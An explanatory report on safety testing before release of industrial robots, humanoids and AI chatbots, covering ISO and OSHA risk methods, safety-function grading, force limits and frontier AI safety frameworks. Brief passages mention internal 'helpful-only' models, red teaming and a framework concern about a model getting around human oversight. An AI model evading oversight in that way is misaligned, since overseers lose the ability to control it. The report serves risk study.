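# Safety testing and risk assessment before release at robotics and AI companies

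## What is checked before a robot or AI product is released, and who decides?

Before release, companies use safety testing and risk assessment to judge what harm a robot or AI system could do and whether that risk is acceptable. This work starts with the first design decisions and often continues after the customer starts using the product. People at the companies that build, install or use the product usually make the decisions. Governments impose duties and can punish failures, but an official seldom has to approve a warehouse robot or a chatbot before release.

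*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around five million. Most robots at work today are single-purpose machines that repeat one job, such as spray-painting cars. Humanoids, which are shaped roughly like people, are far rarer. Makers shipped about 2,500 in 2024, and a projection for 2026 is about 82,000. AI models are software that developers train on large amounts of text and other data. A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with such a model.

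### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard on which more specific machine standards build, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The standard defines *harm* as physical injury or damage to health, such as a broken wrist. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the moving arm that could cause the break. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so an arm in a locked cell carries less risk than the same arm beside a walkway. *Residual risk* is what remains once all protective measures are in place. For example, a fenced robot can still injure the technician who goes inside to repair it. A *safety function* is one whose failure can immediately raise the risk, such as the emergency stop.

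AI developers use some of these words more loosely, since a chatbot has no physical body and can harm people who have never used it. For example, they count a model's knowledge of how to attack software as a hazard. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of hacking exercises with known solutions. *Red teaming* means trying to make a system behave harmfully. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the developer gave more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, several months with unfinished versions of its model GPT-4o before launching it.

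A *safeguard*, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack, keeps a dangerous capability from causing harm. ISO uses the word more narrowly, for guards such as fences and protective devices such as light curtains. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe for public use because it failed every test of weapons-making skill and its filters held up against skilled attackers. An *audit* is an independent check of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard. An outside firm might compare a developer's test records with the developer's published policy.

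### A warehouse robot on its way to the customer

When a company installs a robot arm to stack cartons from a conveyor onto pallets, for example, three parties share the safety work: the maker of the arm, the integrator who builds it into a working installation, and the employer whose staff will work near it. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes this division in its technical manual.

The maker of a robot arm is the first to check its safety. ISO asks the designer to take five steps in order: set the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse; identify the hazards; estimate the risk of each; decide whether that risk needs reducing; and, if so, remove the hazard or reduce the risk. The designer repeats these steps as often as necessary. The maker tests the arm and its safety functions, approves its own design, and provides a manual with the information others need to operate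 and maintain the arm safely.

The integrator adds a gripper, a conveyor and usually a fence to the robot arm, and each addition brings hazards that the arm's maker could not have assessed. OSHA advises a separate risk assessment even for identical robots in one plant, because one may stand beside a walkway and another against a wall, where it could crush somebody. The assessment team lists every task that brings a person near the machine, including tasks unrelated to the robot's work, such as changing a lamp above it. If the design allows the arm to touch people, somebody also has to measure the force and pressure of each likely contact and compare them with the limits for that part of the body. Every team member and the team leader should sign the written risk assessment. The integrator is responsible for completing it before the robot goes into service and for giving the employer the results.

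The integrator then runs a site acceptance test on the robot with the building's own power supply and neighbouring machines, while the employer verifies the results. OSHA says that trusting the integrator or looking over the installation is not enough. It calls for a formal check of drawings, sensors and safety settings, and says nobody should start a hazardous task until the team has validated the assessment and the employer has trained the workers. The employer therefore gives the final approval. In the United States, the robot standards behind these checks are consensus documents that OSHA lists as guidance, not as its own regulations, but employers have a legal duty to keep the workplace safe.

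### How a protective measure changes the estimate

The American method that OSHA follows rates each hazard on the severity of the injury, exposure (how often or how long a person is within reach) and avoidability (whether that person could notice the danger and get away). A 2016 revision gave each factor three levels, according to Plant Services' *Robotics safety gets an upgrade* (2016). A matrix turns the three ratings into a risk level.

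Suppose that cartons jam several times a shift and a worker reaches in to free them while the arm is running. A team might rate the options like this:

| Protective measure | Severity | Exposure | Chance of avoiding the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Serious: the arm can crush a hand | High | Poor: the arm is too fast |
| Warning sign | Serious | High | Poor |
| Arm slowed to 250 mm per second | Serious if the arm traps the hand | High | Good |
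| Gate that stops the arm when opened | Serious | Low: the arm stands still while the worker is inside | Poor if the gate's switch fails |

The sign changes none of the ratings, and OSHA does not allow warnings as the main measure for any risk that starts at medium or above. Slowing the arm helps, which is why robots are limited to 250 mm per second while a programmer stands within reach, but a slower arm would move far fewer cartons. The gate lets the arm keep its speed and nearly eliminates the worker's exposure. However, protecting the worker's hand then depends on a switch, so the switch performs a safety function. The risk level determines how reliable the switch must be, on a scale of performance levels from a to e. Some residual risk remains because a colleague might shut the gate with the worker still inside, so ISO defines this kind of gate as one that never restarts the machine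 just by closing.

These ratings are all judgments, so two teams could disagree about whether a worker has a "poor" chance of pulling back in time. This is one reason to bring in people who know the job and have them all sign.

### A chatbot on its way to the public

The company that trains a chatbot's model usually also tests it, decides on the launch and runs the service. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves to the next. During research, the developer keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems, and begins evaluating it. During internal deployment, the company's staff use the model while colleagues monitor it and test whether it acts as its developers intend. Before external deployment, the developer adds protections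 against misuse by the public.

The most important tests for the launch check whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of skill at which it could contribute to severe harm. A typical threshold is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Developers set out these thresholds in safety frameworks, published policies that link test results to the safeguards they must have before proceeding. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine contained capability thresholds, and nine contained conditions under which the company would halt its deployment plans.

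Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. This arrangement may have changed since. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered the original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems able to hack autonomously.

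When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Some rules also require developers to explain why they went ahead with the release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the European Union, where the company must give its reasons for deployment in a model report. AI models have no equivalent of the site acceptance test, in which the warehouse tries the robot on its own floor before accepting it. An ordinary chatbot user has to rely on what the developer says.

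### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether they built the product to its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the product is safe in real use. A product can pass verification and fail validation because its specification is only a best guess about how it will be used.

OSHA's manual describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its program, and the robot struck the worker. OSHA's possible causes include servicing during automatic operation and too little safeguarding, but not a defective part. The equipment apparently worked as its builders had specified, and they had not allowed for someone cleaning the reflector.

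The same gap can exist when a specification is numerical. A contract might require a robot to perform 99% of its movements as intended. As Rachman and colleagues point out, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day can meet this specification and still make 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

Developers can verify much less of a chatbot's behavior. An engineer can verify that a filter blocks every request on a list, but nobody can write a full specification of how a model should answer anything a person might type. Developers therefore rely mostly on validation, and before release they can only imitate real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access.

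### Two traditions of testing

ISO bases its machinery safety principles on experience of designing and using machines and of accidents involving them, and it gives designers lists of example hazards to look for. It assumes that a hazard left without protective measures will sooner or later lead to harm, so the designer does not need to prove that an exposed blade is dangerous. The designer still has to estimate how often the protection will fail, and engineers have failure rates to work from for switches, relays and brakes.

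An engineer can read a robot arm's reach off a drawing, but AI developers often have to test a model to find out whether a hazard exists at all. OpenAI suspected that its model Astra might reach the highest threshold for cyberattack skills, ran more evaluations, and concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it did. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

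This makes a reassuring result harder to interpret. If a model fails a hacking test, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have drawn it out. In seven of the twelve frameworks METR compared, the company commits to evaluations that do not underestimate the model. Failure rates are also of little help. ISO notes that its concept of failure, an item losing its ability to perform a function, does not apply to items that consist only of software. A model that explains how to build a weapon has not failed in that sense and may be working very well.

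A machine designer has to allow for misuse that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as propping a gate open to save time, while an AI developer faces people who deliberately search for whatever the developer failed to predict.

Safety cases are an attempt to apply the older discipline of machinery safety to AI. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI treats them as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The machinery tradition also has a weakness, since its lists and failure rates help only to the extent that a new machine resembles older ones.

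### What "before deployment" can mean

Release is rarely a single event. The logistics company GXO plans to bring up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). A company in that position could take "before deployment" to mean before the first trial or before the large rollout. Apptronik is to supply the robots as a service, so a date of sale would not settle which meaning applies.

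A safety check done just before a robot begins normal operation comes too late to protect the people who install and program it. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during assembly, installation, testing, programming and maintenance.

AI models pass through similar stages. A developer may let its staff use a model, then give access to selected outsiders, then release it to the public through a service that the developer hosts and can still change or withdraw. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that staff appear to have used before the public could. Staff may also use a different version of the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which companies design to comply with any request and use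 for their own research. Tests of the public version, which has refusals and filters, reveal little about the risks of a helpful-only version.

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* limits it to systems that only the developing organisation can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects definitions based on access and instead uses the work the model does, such as AI research or maintaining the company's core systems, whether or not the public can use the same model. The second definition seems more useful for safety, because a model can still cause harm inside the company after its public release.

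Company policies also differ on which models they cover and when they require safeguards, sometimes within one company. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, where the concern is a model getting around human oversight. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" threshold, and during development for one at the "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level.

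## How does a robot maker assess a machine's risks?

A robot maker starts from ISO 12100, the general machinery standard that ISO published in 2010. As a type-A standard, it gives principles for every machine. Type-B standards deal with one aspect of safety, such as safety distances, and type-C standards cover one kind of machine. Industrial robots have their own type-C standard, ISO 10218, which takes precedence wherever it differs from the more general standards. ISO is revising ISO 12100 and had a draft out for public comment until 14 September 2026. The German standards body DIN lists new material on hygiene among the changes.

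### Limits, misuse and hazards

The designer first writes down the machine's limits. Use limits cover its tasks, operating modes and operators. Space limits cover how far it moves and how much room people need around it, and time limits cover how long the machine and the parts that wear out should last. For the carton-stacking arm described earlier, the designer might specify cartons of up to 15 kg, a reach of two metres, trained adult operators and new brakes every five years. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later because nobody looks for the hazards of a task that isn't listed.

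The limits also have to allow for people who ignore the instructions in predictable ways. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes two early deaths that happened this way. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, jumped over a safety fence to fix a robot. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power. Urada accidentally set the arm moving and it crushed him while colleagues who did not know the controls looked on. In 1984 an American operator, who had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier, crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor. He avoided the entrance that would have stopped the robot, and the back end of the machine crushed him.

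Both men were doing ordinary work and took a shortcut. A designer who expects this can build a higher fence, but can also give workers fewer reasons to cross the rail, for example by making the machine drop less scrap.

The designer looks for hazards at each stage of the machine's life, from transport and assembly to dismantling. Some hazards do not show on a drawing. For example, OSHA points out that one program can call another that runs at a different speed, so the arm may suddenly move in a way a bystander does not expect. A robot may also move right when a worker tells it to move left, for instance because it hangs from the ceiling. A robot that can lift only 3 kg may still do a very dangerous job. ISO 12100 does not cover damage to property, animals or the environment, so a robot that damages only its workpiece poses no risk as the standard defines it.

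### Reducing the risk in a fixed order

The designer estimates the risk of each hazard much as in the American method described earlier, but also considers how likely the dangerous event is. ISO calls risk reduction adequate when it at least meets the law and takes account of the current state of the art. A design that was adequate ten years ago may therefore fall short today if better protection has since become common. ISO 12100 sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk.

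When a risk is too high, the designer has to try three kinds of measure in this order:

1. **Inherently safe design** removes the hazard or reduces the risk without any guard. The designer might round off an edge, use a weaker motor or put the greasing points outside the danger zone. More reliable equipment also counts, because a robot that jams less often brings fewer people within its reach.
2. **Safeguarding** covers what design cannot reasonably remove, with fences, gates that stop the machine and light curtains, which detect a person by means of a row of light beams. The designer adds an emergency stop as a supplement, since it works only if somebody notices the danger and presses it in time.
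3. **Information for use** tells people about the remaining risk through signs, signals and the instruction handbook.

The order makes sense because each step relies more on people's behaviour than the one before. A weak motor limits the machine's force whatever the worker does, a fence protects people unless they climb it, and a sign protects only those who read and obey it. The employer uses measures such as training, permits to work and protective clothing to deal with the risk that remains after the designer's work.

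The designer then assesses the machine again, because a protective measure can create a new hazard. OSHA describes an accident in which the back end of a robot pinned a worker against a post called a "safety pole". OSHA lists the post's position as one possible cause, because it created a place where the robot could crush someone.

### What the robot standard adds

ISO 10218 applies these principles to industrial robots. The 2025 revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), and made explicit many requirements that the 2011 edition had only implied. Part 1, reproduced in BSI's *Robotics* (2025), is for the maker and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) is for the integrator and covers the finished application, including the gripper, workpieces, program and surrounding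 equipment.

| | Maker (Part 1) | Integrator (Part 2) |
|---|---|---|
| What to assess | The arm and its controls | The complete application in its workplace |
| Stopping | Measure the robot's stopping time and distance | Use those figures to place light curtains and scanners |
| Safety functions | Build them and state how reliable they are | Choose the settings and check them |
| Contact with people | Provide any force-limiting function | Show that contacts in this application stay within the limits |
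| Information | Handbook for the integrator | Handbook for the employer |

Part 1 also divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and gives a test for the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. Both parts now cover cybersecurity where it affects safety. OSHA suggests that the employer monitor a checksum once the robot is running. This short code is computed from the safety settings and shows whether anyone has changed them since the last inspection.

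The revision drops the term "collaborative robot", which manufacturers use for arms meant to work beside people without a fence. ISO reasons that only an application can be collaborative, since the danger depends on the job. The same arm might hold a box of paper tissues or a hot metal bolt. A buyer therefore still has to assess the task, even if the arm is labeled collaborative.

Neither part of the standard applies to homes, hospitals or places open to the public, and neither covers the hazards of a robot that moves around. The standard is also voluntary. BSI explains that in the European Union, a robot that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal.

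### Grading a safety function

The performance levels mentioned earlier come from ISO 13849-1, a type-B standard that grades each safety function by its rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave people unprotected. For example, a gate switch fails dangerously if it lets the robot run with the gate open, but not if it stops the robot unnecessarily.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
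|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ |

The rate depends on four properties of the circuit.

*Architecture* is about redundancy. The standard has five categories, B and 1 to 4. In category B, the lowest, a single fault can disable the function. In category 4, two channels do the same job, and the function keeps working even if undetected faults build up.

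*Mean time to dangerous failure* describes how durable each channel is. For parts that wear out with use, the engineer takes the number of operations after which a tenth of the parts have failed dangerously and divides it by a tenth of the operations per year. Suppose that number is one million for a contactor, an electrically operated switch that can cut a motor's power. If the contactor operates 20 times a day, its mean time to dangerous failure is about 1,370 years. If it operates once a minute, the time falls to 19 years. The component maker therefore cannot calculate this time without knowing how often the customer's machine will operate the part.

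*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. With two channels, for example, the controller can compare their signals and keep the robot from restarting if they differ.

Redundancy is vulnerable to *common-cause failure*, in which one cause, such as heat, damp or a power surge, could disable both channels at once. The engineer scores the precautions against this, such as keeping the cables apart, and the design needs at least 65 points out of 100.

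Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, reproduce a worked example that Siemens published for an emergency stop. It has three subsystems, and the stop fails if any one of them does, so the engineer adds their failure rates:

| Subsystem | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Detection: the emergency-stop button | 0.906 × 10⁻⁹ |
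| Evaluation: the safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors that cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ |

The paper gives the total as 7.35 × 10⁻⁹. This is less than a tenth of the 10⁻⁷ limit for performance level e, so the function reaches that level. The total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation. The controller and its modules account for two thirds of the total, so better contactors would reduce it very little.

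The figures are less exact than they look. For the same example, IEC 62061, a parallel standard with its own method of calculation, gives a total of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, and its figure for the contactors is five times as high. Each result meets the highest grade its standard offers for machinery, so the difference does not matter here, but it could for a circuit close to the boundary between grades.

The result also applies only to these components. Ding and colleagues say that rating their own robot cell would require failure data for the devices installed in it. Their robot is a humanoid, which cannot safely lose power, so the contactors have no direct replacement. A high level also does not make up for a poor layout. Urada climbed over the fence and never operated its switch, so a more reliable switch would not have helped.

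### Keeping people at a distance

A light curtain protects people only if the robot has stopped by the time they reach it. Ding and colleagues give the formula from ISO 13855 for the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm per second for walking and 2,000 mm per second for a reaching hand. T is the time from detection until the machine stops. C is the distance a hand can pass through the curtain before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects d millimetres wide, C is 8 × (d − 14).

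Suppose the curtain detects anything at least 30 mm wide, and the arm stops half a second after a person breaks the beam. C is then 8 × 16 = 128 mm, and a walking person covers 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm in that time. The curtain must be at least 928 mm from the hazard.

T is hard to determine because every device in the chain adds a delay. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, the curtain takes 11 milliseconds to respond, the safety controller up to 50, the radio link up to 39 in measurements and the robot's receiver up to 20. The robot then needs up to a second to stop. The total is about 1.1 seconds, the worst case given in the paper. However, the controller allows a radio delay of up to 192 milliseconds before it forces a stop. Using that limit instead raises T to 1.27 seconds, and the curtain would have to be another 245 mm away.

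Some robot cells let people approach while the robot is running. A scanner slows the arm as somebody comes near and stops it when they enter an inner zone, a method called speed and separation monitoring. The zone must include the distance the robot travels before it stops, so a faster robot needs a larger zone. Near a busy aisle, a large zone can lose more time than the higher speed saves, because the robot keeps stopping for people who are just walking past.

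*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj et al., 2026) measured this effect in two working cells at two companies. Over several shifts, a camera recorded where people stood and walked, and software calculated how many stops each permissible zone would have caused. In one cell, the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity in the two cells rose by 9% on average. The smaller zone still met the separation requirement because a smaller zone lowers the robot's permitted speed. A safety engineer reviewed each proposal before anyone applied it, so a camera error could lead to a poor proposal but could not switch off a protective device.

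### Limiting the force of contact

Other applications allow the robot to touch people if the contact is mild enough, which engineers call power and force limiting. ISO first published limits for it in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and moved them into Part 2 of the robot standard in 2025. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the method is now mandatory, but the limits for 29 body regions are only guidance because they are in an annex that ISO labels informative. The annex on separation distances is mandatory.

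The limits differ for two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part, while in transient contact, the body part can recoil. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes transient contact as lasting less than half a second and having limits at least twice as high as those for quasi-static contact.

An integrator can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. When the robot hits it, the spring compresses until robot and body part move at the same speed. At that moment the spring has absorbed the energy of their relative motion, ½μv², where v is the speed at which they met and μ is their combined effective mass. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permissible speed:

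v = F / √(μ × k)

The combined mass μ is m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as the mass of the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's values for the chest: a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. Take a robot with an effective mass of 20 kg, such as an arm with 36 kg of moving parts that carries a 2 kg load:

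- μ = (20 × 40) / (20 + 40) = 13.3 kg
- k = 25 N/mm = 25,000 N/m
- √(μ × k) ≈ 577
- with the basic limit of 140 N, v = 140 / 577 ≈ 0.24 m/s
- with the doubled limit of 280 N for transient contact, v = 280 / 577 ≈ 0.49 m/s

The robot may therefore move at about half a metre per second, roughly a third of walking pace, where it could bump into the chest of a person who can step back. If the person stands against a wall, the lower force limit applies, and the integrator should measure the force, because the formula assumes a body that is free to move. The integrator also has to check the current table. The 2016 specification gives the lower arm an effective mass of 2 kg, while a late draft of the 2025 standard gives the forearm 2.6 kg, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024).

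The limits have weaknesses. They come from studies of when people begin to feel pain, as *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains. Pain usually starts before injury, so the limits should be conservative, but they don't show how severe an injury could be, which is needed for a risk assessment. The limits also assume blunt surfaces. *A General Safety Framework* notes that no ISO standard sets force limits for sharp contacts, so the chest calculation would be no use for an arm that holds a screwdriver.

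A more practical problem is that competent people can read the rules differently. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) examined how the specification ISO/TS 15066 applies to a common case in which a robot presses a hand against a surface, senses the contact and backs off at once. The contact could count as quasi-static because the hand is trapped, or as transient because it is brief. An assessor who uses the specification's 0.6 kg value for a free hand would let one of the tested robots, the UR10e, move at 1.25 m/s, while one who treats the trapped hand as immovable would allow 0.28 m/s.

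The researchers then measured contact forces on four commercial robots. They did not test the higher speeds because they expected forces above 500 newtons, the most their instrument could bear. Even at the lower speeds, all four robots exceeded the 280-newton limit near the centre of their working area, striking with 289 to 427 newtons. For a person's back, however, the formula usually overestimated the force, which would slow the robot for no benefit. One likely reason is that the formula leaves out how quickly a robot senses contact and brakes. Kirschner and colleagues recommend measuring such contacts instead of calculating them. The 2025 standard keeps the same two kinds of contact, so the ambiguity may remain.

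Poor information from makers adds to the error. The formula needs the mass of the robot's moving parts, and the researchers found reliable manufacturer's data for only one of the four robots. They used earlier researchers' estimates for two others, and had to use the robot's total mass for the fourth.

### How practitioners assess risk

Little evidence has been published on how people in industry carry out these assessments, and most of it records opinions. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2025 Fraunhofer survey of German integrators but don't give the number of respondents. Of the problems the integrators reported in setting up collaborative robots, 43.8% concerned the risk assessment, which they considered slow and largely subjective. Three quarters said safety standards limit what these robots can achieve, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often. Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry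 4.0* draws on a survey of 203 European automation professionals and 20 interviews with users, integrators and makers. It also reports that gaps in tools and standards slow down safe deployment.

Interviews suggest that practitioners had moved away from judging the robot alone before the standard did. In *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), several interviewees said they look at the safety of the whole system. The study adds that a work area that keeps changing may be hard to assess.

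Researchers have also watched a few assessors at work. For *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025), four practitioners thought aloud while trying a method that uses a diagram of the robot's task. Three already knew the robot and came from the two organisations that had helped develop the method. A study like this can show where a method confuses people, but four participants are too few to show how it would work across the industry.

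None of this measures how closely assessors agree. Measuring that would require several teams to assess the same cell independently and compare their ratings. In the work of Kirschner and colleagues, two readings of one document led to speeds more than four times apart for the same robot and the same hand, which suggests that the differences between teams could be large.

Measurements on the real machine could settle many such disagreements, but they take time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find a permissible speed for one contact point and one body part. They estimate more than five hours for three contact points and two body parts, so even a minor change to a cell could require up to a working day of measurement. They conclude that this makes flexible workspaces, where the robot's job changes often, uneconomical. The time needed also gives a company a reason not to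 change a cell that has been approved.

The two companies in Bajrami and colleagues' test hesitated to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change would require a new risk assessment. The researchers could not recruit a third. In the survey they cite, 66% of respondents said that safety data would help them assess risks, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a robot cell already in operation. The researchers suggest using their method before a cell goes into service, which would avoid the second assessment. However, the method relies on recordings of people around the working robot, and the researchers found that traffic differed noticeably even between similar cells.

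## Why are walking robots and robots that learn hard to certify?

When something goes wrong with an ordinary industrial robot, most protective measures cut the power and the arm stops. Ding and colleagues, the Siemens engineers whose humanoid cell appeared earlier, call such a machine *fail-passive* because it needs neither energy nor computing to stay safe. Cutting the power to a robot walking on two legs makes it fall over, which creates a new hazard. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch with the safety standards the *fail-passive gap*. Robots whose behaviour comes from training, which can include humanoids, are also hard to certify because engineers cannot list in advance all the ways these robots might go wrong.

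### When stopping is a hazard

The electrical standard EN 60204-1 defines three ways of stopping a machine, and all three suit a robot arm better than a walking robot.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Effect on a walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | The robot falls |
| 1 | It goes off once the machine has stopped under control | The robot stays up while stopping, then needs a posture it can hold without power |
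| 2 | It stays on | The robot stands for as long as its software, sensors and battery work |

In a category 2 stop, safety depends on software continuing to work. A failed sensor or an overloaded motor could make the robot fall during the stop or a minute after it.

The fall itself can be dangerous. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, report for a study group of the engineering association IEEE that the average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. All but two of the makers they looked at use hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. As a rough estimate, treat the robot as a uniform rod of length L that tips over with its feet in place. Its top hits the floor at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration of gravity:

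√(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 m/s

That is about 25 km/h. In the earlier example of a robot arm bumping into a person's chest, the limit was about half a metre per second.

A walking robot commanded to freeze in the middle of a step could tip over, because it first has to put its raised foot down in the right place. With both feet on the ground, it can slow down quickly. The shortest safe stopping time therefore depends on when the command arrives, and the engineer has to plan for the worst moment.

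This also affects where to put a light curtain, because the robot may be walking towards it as a person walks in. In the 1.1 seconds that the Siemens cell needs at worst, a person walking at the standard's 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m, and a robot walking at, say, 0.5 m/s covers another 0.55 m. The total is about 2.3 m, in a cell that measures about 3 m by 1.5 m. Ding and colleagues dealt with this by restricting where the robot walked and how fast.

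### What the Siemens engineers could rate

Ding and colleagues built a work cell to find out where certification fails. A Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, walked between two workstations along a conveyor, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio. The robot then had to reach a balanced standstill and stay there until an operator reset the system.

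Everything outside the robot was conventional. The light curtain, emergency stop and safety controller are certified components, so an engineer can rate that part of the chain with the standard method for calculating performance levels. The researchers have not yet done the full calculation for their own cell, but the Siemens emergency-stop example in the previous section reached level e with similar equipment.

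In that example, the last step was for two contactors to cut the power. In the humanoid cell, a radio receiver on the robot and the balancing software replace them, and neither has a known failure rate. The receiver runs on the G1's ordinary onboard computer, which its maker did not design for safety functions. A safety-rated computer could solve that part of the problem, but not the part caused by the balancing software. That software belongs to the robot's maker, and the researchers did not know how often it fails, how many of its own faults it detects or what the robot does when a fault occurs. Without that information, the whole chain has no performance level, no matter how reliable the light curtain is.

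In the one stopping test that the team reports in full, they cut communication in four ways, three times each, and the G1 reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are weak evidence, though, because a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have a 28% chance of passing all twelve. The team left the full measurement of stopping distances for a later study.

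One way to narrow the gap is to train a second program that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely from its current position and intervenes before a safe stop becomes impossible. Ding and colleagues say that this could reduce the risk, but that a prediction learned from data does not provide the failure rate a certifier needs. They similarly left their own robot's laser sensor out of the safety argument. The sensor stopped the robot in front of obstacles, but they had not established how reliable it was.

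### How Agility changed its Digit robot

Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a humanoid robot that moves goods in warehouses and factories. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the robot's only safety function by the third generation was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if it lost contact with the controller.

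The next version carried its safety controller on board. This controller can step in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Agility also added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes this as a stop in which the motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling. With these changes, a lost radio link no longer has to end in a fall. Agility does not explain how Digit would stay upright if the fault were in the balancing software itself, which the Siemens engineers could not rate.

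Agility decided that this was not enough to protect people nearby, so it kept every working Digit behind physical barriers. Barriers solve most of the problem but take up space. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes the company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, as saying that a warehouse cannot put each of 150 robots inside its own plexiglass walls.

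Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without walls separating it from people. When software on an Nvidia computer inside the robot detects a person, the robot moves out of the way, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

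Sitting down is a reasonable response to the fail-passive gap, since a seated robot may be able to hold its position without power. It also lowers the robot's centre of gravity, which makes a fall less likely. It does less to make a fall harmless, because by the same rough calculation as before, the top of a robot kneeling at a height of one metre would still hit the floor at 5.4 m/s. Sitting down also takes time, and someone running round a corner may reach the robot before it has finished.

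The larger change is that Digit 5 relies on detecting people instead of on a barrier, which would protect workers even if the robot failed to detect them. Agility Robotics gives no performance level for this detection. The company calls its goal *cooperative safety*, meaning that the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them. This excludes tasks that involve touching people, such as helping a patient out of bed.

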